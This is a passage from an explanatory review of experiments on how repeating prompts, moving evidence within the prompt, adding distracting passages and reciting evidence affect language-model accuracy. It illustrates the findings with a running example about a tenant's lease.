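The two experiments use the word "question" for different things. In Xu and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the question contains all the facts, so repeating it repeats nearly everything the model needs. In Shaier and colleagues' prompts, the facts are in the passage, which appears only once. For Ana, the main designs would look like this:

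| Design | Order of the prompt | Is the lease repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| Leviathan and colleagues | lease, question, lease, question | yes |
| Shaier and colleagues, main test | lease, question, question | no |
| Shaier and colleagues, question on both sides | question, lease, question | no |

In the main test, the model can already use the whole lease when it processes the first copy of the question, and the added copies don't change how it processes the lease, so the theory gives little reason to expect a gain.

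The theory has more trouble explaining the results when one copy of the question comes before the passage and one after. The model then processes Ana's age before any clause, which should help it identify the exemption. Yet average accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below the 73.7% for a single question after the passage. This may be partly because the tests left little room to improve. On the SQuAD dataset, the models already scored between 90% and 99%, and on the Natural Questions dataset, both large and small models levelled off at around 70%.

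*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. Putting the question before the picture changed how the model represented the picture, but the answer then drew too little on the question, which was now hundreds of tokens away. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0% on one benchmark in this order and 35.1% with the question last. Repeating the question after the picture recovered most of the difference. The researchers had to repeat the picture as well to beat the best order without repetition. The picture serves as the source here, so the result also supports the view that repeating the question mainly makes up for a bad order, while repeating the source can improve on the best one.

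Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to replicate the gains from Xu and colleagues' method in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, using 750 hand-checked reasoning tasks and six models. Accuracy rose significantly for the two Llama 3 models but not for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro. But Xu and colleagues had reported an average gain of only about 2.7 points for the GPT models. A gain that small would usually not be significant in a chi-squared test with 750 tasks, so the study does not rule it out.

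### Repeating only the least predictable tokens

Widjaja and colleagues avoid a full second copy by repeating only the tokens that are hardest to predict. The score for a token $t_i$ is

$$-\log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the token. A token with a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores about 4.6. In Ana's lease, "65" would probably score high, because the words before it say little about which age the landlord chose.

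Calculating the scores exactly would require running the prompt through the whole model first. Widjaja and colleagues instead train a small network to recognise high-scoring tokens from the model's calculations partway through its layers. They then append the top 15% of tokens to the prompt under the words "Pay attention to these key tokens". Their results for Qwen2.5-3B show the percentage of correct answers:

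| Benchmark | One copy | Full second copy | Selected tokens repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 76.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| MMLU | 62.5 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| MedQA | 47.5 | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| SciQ | 90.3 | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 27.8 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 87.3 | 85.5 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 77.7 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| RULER, 8,000 tokens | 80.0 | 82.3 | 83.8 |
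| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 72.3 | 72.3 | 73.2 |

On the first seven benchmarks, the average was 66.9% with one copy, 68.5% with two and 68.3% when only selected tokens were repeated. Partial repetition kept most of the gain while storing about 59% as many tokens as full repetition and using 79% as much computation to process the prompt. Repeating random tokens or the most predictable ones helped much less. A practical drawback is that each model needs its own selection network.

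Full repetition lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.5% to 60.3%, its clearest loss in these experiments. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the drop is roughly 300 answers and is unlikely to be chance. Widjaja and colleagues suggest that the doubled prompt may be too long for the model to use well. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the doubled prompts' average length of only 471 tokens, and with the gains from full repetition on RULER at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The effect also depends on the model. With full repetition, Gemma 4-E4B lost about one point on MMLU, while Llama 3.2-3B gained slightly.

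RULER tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text. Full repetition raised the score by 1.5 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.3 at 8,000, but didn't raise it at 16,000. Partial repetition did better at every length, though here Widjaja and colleagues repeated 30% of the tokens and included neighbouring words. The neighbours matter because a token can be a fragment of a word, and because "65" alone isn't enough to tell whether the exemption covers tenants over or under that age. With 1,300 questions and no reported significance tests, differences of a point or two are only suggestive.

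Widjaja and colleagues also tested a proposal by Leviathan and colleagues to make repetition more efficient by deleting the first copy's stored keys and values once the model has processed the second copy. Average accuracy fell to 64.4%, lower than with one copy. The answer may therefore depend on both copies, but this variant ran on different software from the main conditions, which could account for part of the difference.

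### A replication on newer models

Akhmedova's *Copy-Pasting Your Prompt Twice Makes LLMs Smarter* repeats Leviathan and colleagues' experiment on 13 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tests ran on the platform of orq.ai, a company that also published the article on its blog. They covered six of the original benchmarks and three kinds of repetition: a plain second copy, a second copy introduced by "Let me repeat that:", and three copies.

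Of 170 comparisons between repetition and a single copy, 100 showed a significant improvement and 15 a significant loss, this time at the 5% threshold. About four in each direction would be expected by chance. Many of the comparisons share a baseline, because the eight cheaper models were each tested with all three kinds of repetition on the same questions. Even so, the direction of the effect agrees with the original experiment.

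The gains were again largest on the list tasks. A plain second copy raised accuracy on NameIndex by an average of 46 points in the six models that did not reason by default and by 10 points in the seven that did. On ARC-Challenge, both groups changed by less than one point. Thirteen of the 15 significant losses came from models with reasoning switched on. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on OpenBookQA fell 8 points from 89%.

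Reasoning did not make repetition redundant for DeepSeek V3 or GPT-5.4 on the NameIndex task. Akhmedova ran both models with reasoning on and off. For DeepSeek V3, reasoning alone changed accuracy by −5 points, repetition alone by +71, and the two together by +70. For GPT-5.4, the changes were +5, +53 and +53. Whether reasoning can replace the second copy may depend on whether the model writes out the list and counts through it.

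Some of the article's numbers are inconsistent. It gives GPT-5.4's starting accuracy on MiddleMatch as 47% in one place and 26% in another. It also reports a 2-point loss as significant, which is impossible under McNemar's test with its stated sample of 100 questions. The large effects would remain despite errors of this size, but the exact counts of wins and losses are less reliable.

Akhmedova recommends repetition for RAG systems that overlook a constraint in one of their documents. None of the six benchmarks contains retrieved documents, so Akhmedova is extrapolating from a task of finding names in a list.

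### From accuracy to faithfulness

The list tasks provide some evidence about faithfulness, because a model can't have memorised which name comes 25th on a list. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's rise from 21% to 97% is therefore a rise in faithfulness as well as accuracy.

Ok and Lee's experiment comes closer to ordinary documents. When the passage came after the options, the models made almost no use of it, scoring about the same as when Ok and Lee removed it. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%. The simplest explanation is that the models had started to use the passage, though repeating the options without a passage would have been a useful control. Putting the passage first instead gave 69.3% without adding any text.

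Both results concern short answers with one correct choice. A model that picks a name from a list or a letter from four options has little opportunity to add anything that isn't in the source. Even when longer answers are possible, the scoring can miss such additions. Shaier and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right words appeared anywhere in it. For example, one of their passages gives the release date of *Deadpool 2*, and a reply with the right date and an invented running time would have been marked correct.

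No published experiment appears to have compared the number of unsupported claims in long answers or summaries with and without a repeated source, though the tools to do so exist. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) scores the faithfulness of long summaries section by section and finds that it is usually lowest at the end. For short summaries, the decline was about the same with sources of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, but it grew worse as the summaries became longer. The decline therefore seems to depend more on the length of the output than on the length of the source. Repeating the source changes only the input, so it may not prevent this decline.

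A suitable experiment would give models one copy of the documents in some trials and two in others, then check every claim in the answers. It would need to report the number of claims, since a model can reduce its errors by writing less. It should also count misreadings and additions separately, because repetition may affect them differently. A second copy of Ana's lease gives the model another chance to connect the exemption with her age. But if a subscription policy doesn't mention priority email support, a second copy adds nothing that would correct a model inclined to answer "yes".

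## Experiments that move the evidence within the prompt

Repeating a lease in a prompt adds a second copy of each clause and places that copy closer to the answer. Some of the benefit of repetition could therefore come from placement. Moving a passage without copying it measures the effect of placement alone, and one experiment from 2026 tests copying and placement separately.

### The original experiment

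The pattern got its name from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages per question. One passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, meaning text that does not help with the question and may mislead. The researchers picked distractors that a search program rated as close matches to the question but that lacked the answer. They then moved the answer passage to different places in the list. With 20 passages, the percentage of correct answers was:

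| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages and 88.3% when given only the passage containing the answer. When that passage was the tenth in the prompt, the model did slightly worse than with no passages.

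The often-quoted drop of more than 20 points is for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Claude 1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than five points, and LongChat did better with the evidence at the start but recovered little when it was at the end. The pattern also depended on model size. The smallest Llama 2 model did better only when the evidence was at the end of the prompt, while the two larger ones showed the full U-shaped pattern, doing better with evidence at either end than in the middle.

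These scores may understate the effect on faithfulness, because a model that overlooked the tenth passage could still answer many of the questions from memory.

Liu and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the U-shaped accuracy curve. The first was that models expect search results to be in order of relevance. The researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, but the curve was still U-shaped. The second was that the distractors were too hard to distinguish from the answer passage. Replacing them with random Wikipedia passages raised accuracy, but the models still had trouble using the whole prompt.

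Putting the question both before and after the passages barely changed the results, much as Shaier and colleagues later found. The same change helped much more on a simpler task, in which the model had to look up one random code in a list of 300 pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo's worst score was 45.6% with the code only after the list, but it answered perfectly with the code both before and after. A model that already has the code can look for an exact match as it processes the list, whereas a question about a passage seldom matches the passage word for word.

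### How large the effect is in newer models

*HELMET* (2024) extended the test to prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found a less regular pattern. Models generally did best when the evidence was near the end of the prompt. In long prompts, they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start.

In October 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-passage design in four languages, with 500 questions in each. They tested eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion. The table gives the difference in percentage points between the best and worst of the five positions for four of the models, without extended reasoning:

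| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |

Most models still did better with the answer at the start or end than in the middle, but the differences were small. Some of the remaining gap may be chance, because the best and worst of five scores will usually differ even if position has no effect. If a model's results at any two positions differed on one question in ten for reasons unrelated to position, the best and worst of five scores on 500 questions would be about 2.3 points apart on average, which is roughly the figure for GPT-5.2.

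The new study's test was easier than the 2023 one because it used random distractors from the same dataset instead of close matches from a search. But the older models still showed the effect with random distractors, so much of the improvement probably comes from the models. Twenty passages is also a short prompt by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about prompts of 100,000 tokens.

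Reasoning flattened the curve further. Li, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. On about two-thirds, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting passages or missed the most relevant one.

Position bias still appears in some settings. In a separate test with multiple-choice questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points depending on whether the correct option was A, B, C or D, even when the model was prompted to think step by step.

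### Separating repetition from placement

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a test called Context Rot Evaluation, which separately varies the position of a maths word problem and the number of copies in the prompt. The researchers surrounded the problem with other maths problems and their solutions, with unanswered maths problems, or with unrelated text from Wikipedia and the news. The prompts were about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long.

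At 8,000 tokens, they compared four arrangements: the problem once at the end, once in the middle, twice in the middle, and once in each place. For each model they used the surrounding text that caused it the most trouble, which was solved problems for Qwen 2.5-7B and unanswered problems for the other eight. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | End | Middle | Twice in the middle | Middle and end |
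|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90 | 4 | 4 | 94 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98 | 22 | 70 | 98 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 44 | 68 | 100 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 64 | 74 | 92 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 64 | 86 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 94 | 80 | 94 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 72 | 96 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94 | 40 | 92 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 84 | 98 |

The averages over the nine models are 96% with the evidence at the end, 52% with it in the middle, 72% with two copies in the middle, and 96% with one copy in each place. Repeating the evidence in the middle thus recovered a little under half of the loss. A copy at the end recovered all of it, and adding one in the middle made no visible difference.

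The benefit of repetition alone varied widely. MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5 gained about 50 points from a second copy of the problem in the middle of the prompt, while Qwen gained nothing. Kimi k2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 restated the problem in only 4% to 7% of their answers, whether the prompt had one copy in the middle or two, so their gains came from the extra copy and not from restating the problem themselves.

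In the first five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers to a problem in the middle of the prompt matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems. For a problem at the end, the share was 22%. Much of that is probably coincidence, since many of the answers are small whole numbers. Qwen's errors were the most consistent. With solved problems around the target at 8,000 tokens, all of its wrong answers matched the answer to the last solved problem in the prompt.

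In many of these cases, the model seems to have solved the wrong problem. This limits what we can learn about sources from the experiment, because a copy of the problem at the end also shows the model which of many similar problems to solve. A copy of a source passage at the end would not necessarily help in the same way. In Ana's case, the equivalent would be mixing her question in with other tenants' questions, without involving the lease.

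With unrelated text around the problem, position mattered much less. At 8,000 tokens, the first five models scored within four points of their end-of-prompt result when the problem was in the middle, and three of them did so at every length. Qwen was the clear exception, dropping about 30 points at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

When the surrounding problems were already solved, the vulnerable models got worse as the prompt grew. MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points in the middle position at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000. The newer models were steadier, and three of the four stayed within four points of their end-position score at 64,000 tokens. But all four lost between 18 and 54 points at that length when the surrounding problems were unanswered.

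Adding a copy at the end was also less reliable in the longest prompts. It brought MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5 back to within two points of their end-position scores, but Qwen and GLM-4.7-FlashX remained 10 and 12 points below theirs.

Each percentage in these comparisons is based on 50 problems, so a 10-point gap is five problems, and the margin of error for a score near 50% is about plus or minus 14 points. Most conditions used a single random sample. When the researchers drew a second sample for DeepSeek-V3.2 among unanswered problems, its score in the middle of the longest prompt rose from 76% to 90%. The largest effects are much larger than this variation, but the ranking of the models is unreliable. In a smaller test with science questions, all nine models scored lower in the middle, by 6 to 40 points, but only Qwen's drop was significant after correction for the number of tests.

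### Sorting documents by attention

If a model makes better use of text near the end of the prompt, a system could move the relevant document there, provided it can identify that document. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, use the model's own attention to do this:

1. Put the documents and the question in the prompt, and let the model generate one token.
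2. Add up the attention from that token to each document, across all layers and heads.
3. Reorder the documents so that the one with the most attention comes last.
4. Repeat these steps a few times, then let the model answer from the final order.

The method works because a relevant document tends to receive more attention than a distractor in the same position. It needs several passes because position also affects attention. Suppose a distractor would get an attention score of 1 in the first of five positions, 2 in the second, and so on up to 5. The relevant document scores 2.2 times what a distractor would in the same position.

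If the relevant document starts in first place, it scores 2.2 and overtakes only the document that scores 2, so it moves to second place. There it scores 4.4 and moves to fourth place, where it scores 8.8 and moves to the end.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the method on 990 questions about invented people, whose short biographies GPT-4 had written, so no model could answer from memory, as with the list tasks in Leviathan and colleagues' experiment. In prompts of 30,000 tokens, which held about 180 biographies, sorting more than doubled the accuracy of two small open models. It also raised the accuracy of a third, which had extra training on questions about long documents, to that of Claude 2.

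In the five-document example, a shortcut looks possible. Dividing each score by the score that position alone would produce gives 2.2 for the relevant document and 1 for all the others, so one pass would be enough. In June 2026, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tried this on the same kind of questions. They set aside the documents with the highest attention, which probably include the relevant one, and used the rest to estimate how attention varies with position. They then subtracted this estimate from each document's score or divided the score by it. The percentages of correct answers, over 600 questions, were:

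| Method | YaRN-Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 35.8 | 72.8 |
| One pass | 47.2 | 94.8 |
| One pass, corrected for position | 55.8 | 94.8 |
| Five passes | 70.7 | 95.5 |

For the Instruct model, an ordinary single pass already put the relevant document almost last (165th of about 166, on average), so there was little left to correct. For YaRN, which strongly favours recent text, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one pass and five.

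How much the relevant document stands out may depend on its position, unlike in the example. If a model hardly responds to a document 25,000 tokens back, the score contains little sign of relevance to recover, and the document has to move closer to stand out. Tang and colleagues did not measure whether this happens.

The evidence comes from only one dataset and two models built on Llama 2. The researchers tuned the correction on the same questions they used for the final scores. This would normally inflate its scores, so it doesn't weaken the finding that the correction falls short. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote the paper, and the human authors checked that the results came from code that had actually run.

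Attention sorting also has practical drawbacks. With five passes, the model must process a long prompt five times, and the method needs the model's attention weights, which users of commercial models generally can't see.

### Using the search ranking to choose the order

A cheaper approach relies on the ranking that the search program has already produced. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, place the best-ranked passages at the two ends of the list and the worst in the middle. For $k$ passages, the one with rank $i$ goes to position

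$$\frac{i+1}{2} \text{ if } i \text{ is odd, and } \; k + 1 - \frac{i}{2} \text{ if } i \text{ is even.}$$

With five passages, the order becomes 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. In tests with two open models, two search programs and two sets of questions, the new order made almost no difference with few passages but consistently improved results with many.

Some RAG toolkits both move and repeat the most relevant passage. *AutoRAG* (2024) describes an option that puts it at both the start and the end of the prompt, and *RAGSmith* (2025) does the same with the top one or two passages. Since this changes repetition and placement together, a gain could come from either.

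It also makes a ranking mistake more harmful. Suppose a search for Ana's rent ranks the March clause first and the exemption fourth. The increase would then appear twice, in both favoured positions, while the exemption would appear once, somewhere in the middle, so the model would be more likely to answer 990 euros.

Another approach uses the ranking only to select passages, then arranges them in the order they appeared in the source. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (2024) does this, and *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) adopts a similar method. The original order matters when parts of a text refer to each other. For example, an exemption that begins "The above increase does not apply" makes sense only if the March clause comes before it.

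### Repeating documents to put linked facts in order

Some answers depend on several documents. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), which tested models including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, reports that performance fell sharply when the evidence was spread across the prompt. The order of the pieces of evidence can also matter.

Suppose a letting agency's file lists the rent for every flat on one page and says on the next that Ana lives in flat 12. Under causal attention, the model processes the rents before it reaches the page that identifies the relevant flat. The reverse order would be more useful, but a search program can't reliably determine that in advance.

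*Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) solves this by repeating the whole set of documents. If the original order is A, B, two copies give A, B, A, B, which contains B followed by A. The paper proves that $k$ copies of $k$ documents contain every possible order, because one can take the first document needed from the first copy, the next from the second, and so on.

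Fewer copies are often enough. Another copy is needed only when a document comes earlier in the original list than the document it directly follows in the useful order. Two copies therefore contain five of the six possible orders of three documents, all except the exact reverse, and 12 of the 24 possible orders of four.

Yu, Kim and colleagues tested how much order matters by giving four open models only the documents needed for each question, in every possible order. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Answers from the best order scored 10 to 26 points higher than those from the worst. These figures probably overstate the effect. The researchers defined the best order as the one in which the model gave the correct answer the highest probability, so some gap would appear even if order had only random effects.

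The tests of repetition do not have this problem. They also included distractors. Two types of question in the HotpotQA dataset allow a useful comparison. A "bridge" question requires a fact from one document to make use of another, as with Ana's flat. A "comparison" question sets two separate facts side by side, such as two dates of birth, so the order should matter less. The F1 scores were:

| Model | Bridge, one copy | Bridge, two copies | Comparison, one copy | Comparison, two copies |
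|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.2 | 66.8 | 49.3 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1 | 45.8 | 34.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.7 | 70.3 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 44.2 | 49.7 | 26.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.7 | 72.7 | 66.9 | 64.7 |

All five models improved on bridge questions, and four of the five got slightly worse on comparison questions. This fits the idea that repetition helps by supplying a better order. The pattern is less clear in a second dataset, where scores on comparison questions also rose by two to six points. The largest gain there was on questions that combine both types and need four documents. Llama 3.1-8B's score on these rose from 34.9 to 65.1 with two copies and to 68.2 with three.

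Another check points to document order as the cause. When the researchers tried all 120 orders of five-document sets, repetition helped most in the orders where one copy had worked worst. In another test, a second copy made Llama's and Phi's scores nearly independent of the position of the supporting documents.

Memory cannot explain the results of their artificial task, because it used random numbers. Each prompt described ten lists of three numbers by stating which number came immediately before which, and the model had to work backwards from the last number of a list to the first. With one copy of the description, accuracy ranged from about 0% to 60% depending on the model. Repeating the description raised accuracy by 30 to 70 percentage points.

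Qwen's accuracy on this task eventually fell as the number of copies grew, but not when the prompt contained only the list in question. Copying the whole context also copies the distractors, which is a bigger problem when a search returns a lot of irrelevant text. With up to 100 retrieved documents, two copies raised Llama's score on two-document questions only from 12.9 to 17.0.

### Why position may matter less in real retrieval

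A system that places its best-ranked passages in the best positions relies on those passages being helpful. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, argue that highly ranked passages are often unhelpful, because a good search program also ranks misleading passages highly.

To measure how misleading a passage is, they give a model the question with one irrelevant passage and tell it to decline if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect is

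$$1 - P(\text{the model declines}).$$

A passage that scores above 0.8 counts as a hard distractor. With modern search programs, which compare embeddings, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages. For Ana's question, the agent's mistaken note about 990 euros would be a likely hard distractor, since it mentions her name and a rent.

In a controlled test with Qwen 2.5-7B, researchers placed one relevant passage among four weak distractors. Accuracy was 80.8% with the relevant passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last. Hard distractors also had more effect at the ends of the list, where they misled the model in 36% to 44% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% in the middle. Adding a hard distractor lowered accuracy by about six points when it was in the middle and seven when it was last, a larger effect than moving the relevant passage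 had.

Cuconasu and colleagues then used real search results for 1,500 questions and compared five orders. Two kept or reversed the search ranking, one was random, and two used the controlled results to place passages where they should help most or mislead least. With the top five passages, Qwen's accuracy was 71.7% when the best-ranked passages were placed where they should help most and 71.0% when the order was random. No order differed significantly from random with five passages, for any of the four models or four search set-ups. With ten passages, one order differed significantly in one comparison, by about two points, which is no more than chance would produce among dozens of comparisons at the 5% level.

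Their explanation is that moving the top passages to favoured positions helps relevant passages and hard distractors alike, so the two effects cancel out. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Position had a fairly small effect even in the controlled test, so one might expect a difference of about a point with real search results even without any cancelling. A more direct test would be to remove the hard distractors from those results and check whether order begins to matter.

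The null result also does not contradict Jin and colleagues, who found a benefit only with large numbers of passages. Cuconasu and colleagues stopped at ten because the additional passages their search programs found were mostly irrelevant. In a system that limits passages in the same way, their order matters little, and keeping misleading ones out of the prompt will probably improve the answers more than reordering will.

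Memory may hide part of the effect here as well. Llama 3.3-70B answered 92.2% of the questions in one of the three datasets correctly with no passages, so the order of the passages could make little difference. The three smaller models answered only 20% to 31% of the questions about obscure people and things in another dataset from memory, and the position of the relevant passage made more difference on those questions. The averages in these experiments may therefore understate the effect of position for questions about private documents such as Ana's lease.

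## Experiments on added length, distracting text and quoting the relevant passage

Repeating a search result also repeats its irrelevant passages. If only one of twenty passages bears on Ana's rent, the model receives the other nineteen twice, in a prompt twice as long. Repeating only the relevant passage would avoid this, but someone has to choose it. The simplest method is to have the model choose the passage and write it out before answering.

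### What extra length costs

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether longer input lowers performance even when the model can still find the evidence. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), short programs (HumanEval), and VarSum, in which the model adds three of 50 listed variables. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only word-for-word matches as correct.

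At 30,000 tokens with essays as filler, Llama 3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, but its accuracy on the same problems was 24.2% lower than without filler.

Essays might distract a model, so the researchers also tried blank spaces in their place. The losses were mostly smaller, but both open models still lost at least 7% on every task at 30,000 spaces. In one example, x1 was 100, x2 was equal to x1, and the model had to find x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces in the prompt, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2.

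In a third version, the researchers blocked all attention to the filler, so the model could use only the evidence and the question, now far apart. Llama's percentages of correct answers were:

| Task | No filler | 3,750 tokens | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 97.0 | 86.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 81.8 | 66.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 51.5 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 41.7 |
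| HumanEval | 57.3 | 51.8 | 35.3 | 40.8 | 7.3 |

Accuracy also fell when the spaces came first and the evidence was right next to the question, so the distance between the evidence and the question can't be the whole explanation. At 30,000 spaces, the losses reached 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B.

The title's claim that length alone causes the damage goes a little too far, though. Blocking the filler leaves the extra distance, and moving the filler to the front leaves text that the model attends to, so no version removes both. The two models use rotary position encodings, which depend only on the distance between tokens, so blocked filler placed in front of the evidence would leave their calculations almost unchanged. Length must therefore cause harm through distance, attention to the filler, or both.

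Repeating the lease and question in full lengthens the prompt without adding distance between the last copy of the lease and the last question. This resembles the version with spaces in front, except that the extra text is useful. Harm from the added length may help explain why Widjaja and colleagues saw no gain from fully repeating prompts of 16,000 tokens.

Larger commercial models lost less. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost nothing on VarSum, 1.0 point on MMLU, 3.1 on HumanEval and 7.0 on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. The Claude results are best set aside. Claude's MMLU score fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Its published figures for VarSum and HumanEval are also identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.

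### What related but unhelpful passages cost

Blank space contains no wrong answers, but search results often do.

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much one distracting passage harms models' answers when the right passage is also in the prompt. The researchers scored distractors by their distracting effect, the measure that Cuconasu and colleagues later used, and called those above 0.8 hard and those below 0.2 weak. Seven open models answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset with the right passage alone or with one distractor added. The researchers averaged the results with a distractor over both orders of the two passages.

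Average accuracy was 81.5% with the right passage alone, 78.7% with a weak distractor and 72.0% with a hard one. The loss from a hard distractor ranged from 11.5 points for Qwen 2.5-3B to 5.9 for the much larger Llama 3.3-70B.

In one of their examples, the question asks which film featured the song "On the Road Again", and the right passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor describes it as a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, although both passages were evidence against it. A model could make a similar mistake if the letting agent's file contained a correction such as "Ana does not owe 990".

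Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found much larger losses in some reasoning models. They added a random document, an unrelated chat history or a hard distractor to problems from 11 datasets. A language model wrote the hard distractors specifically for each question, and a filter removed cases in which the added text might help. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, the scores were:

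| Model | No distractor | Random document | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |

In this test, Gemini lost the fewest points of any model when given a random document, but it lost about 50 when given a distractor written to mislead it, so a model that copes well with random text may still be easily misled. Distractors written for the test may be more misleading than those a search would usually find. Tests with retrieved passages are therefore a better guide to how ordinary RAG systems perform, while tests like this one are more useful for judging bad cases.

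The paper's headline figure of an 80% drop is for one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and uses the harmonic mean of the 11 scores, which depends heavily on the lowest one. This model's score on one tool-use task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary average fell by about 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

Distracting text can mislead a model through its structure as well as its topic. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) filled prompts with 300 records about invented entities. Accuracy appeared to fall more when the distractors shared the right record's format and gave plausible alternative answers than when they had similar names, although the study did not test that difference directly. A file of other tenants' leases on the same printed form would pose a similar problem to the solved problems in Zhang and colleagues' experiment,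 which gave the model wrong answers to copy.

None of these experiments repeated the distractors. A full second copy doesn't change the balance between evidence and distractors under the arithmetic for attention shares, so there is no strong reason to expect twice the damage. But full repetition doesn't remove the distractors either, and it has the drawbacks of added length.

### Writing out the evidence first

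Du and colleagues proposed a remedy that shortens the prompt. The model first recites the relevant information from the long text. It then receives a new prompt with only the recited evidence and the question, as if in a new chat.

On GSM8K problems with essays as filler, Mistral-7B's accuracy was:

| Filler tokens | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
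| Recite, then answer | 76.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

With the most filler, recitation recovered nearly all of the loss. It also added 5.6 points when there was no filler to remove, so some of the benefit must come from writing the problem out, as in the experiments that repeat a question, or from chance.

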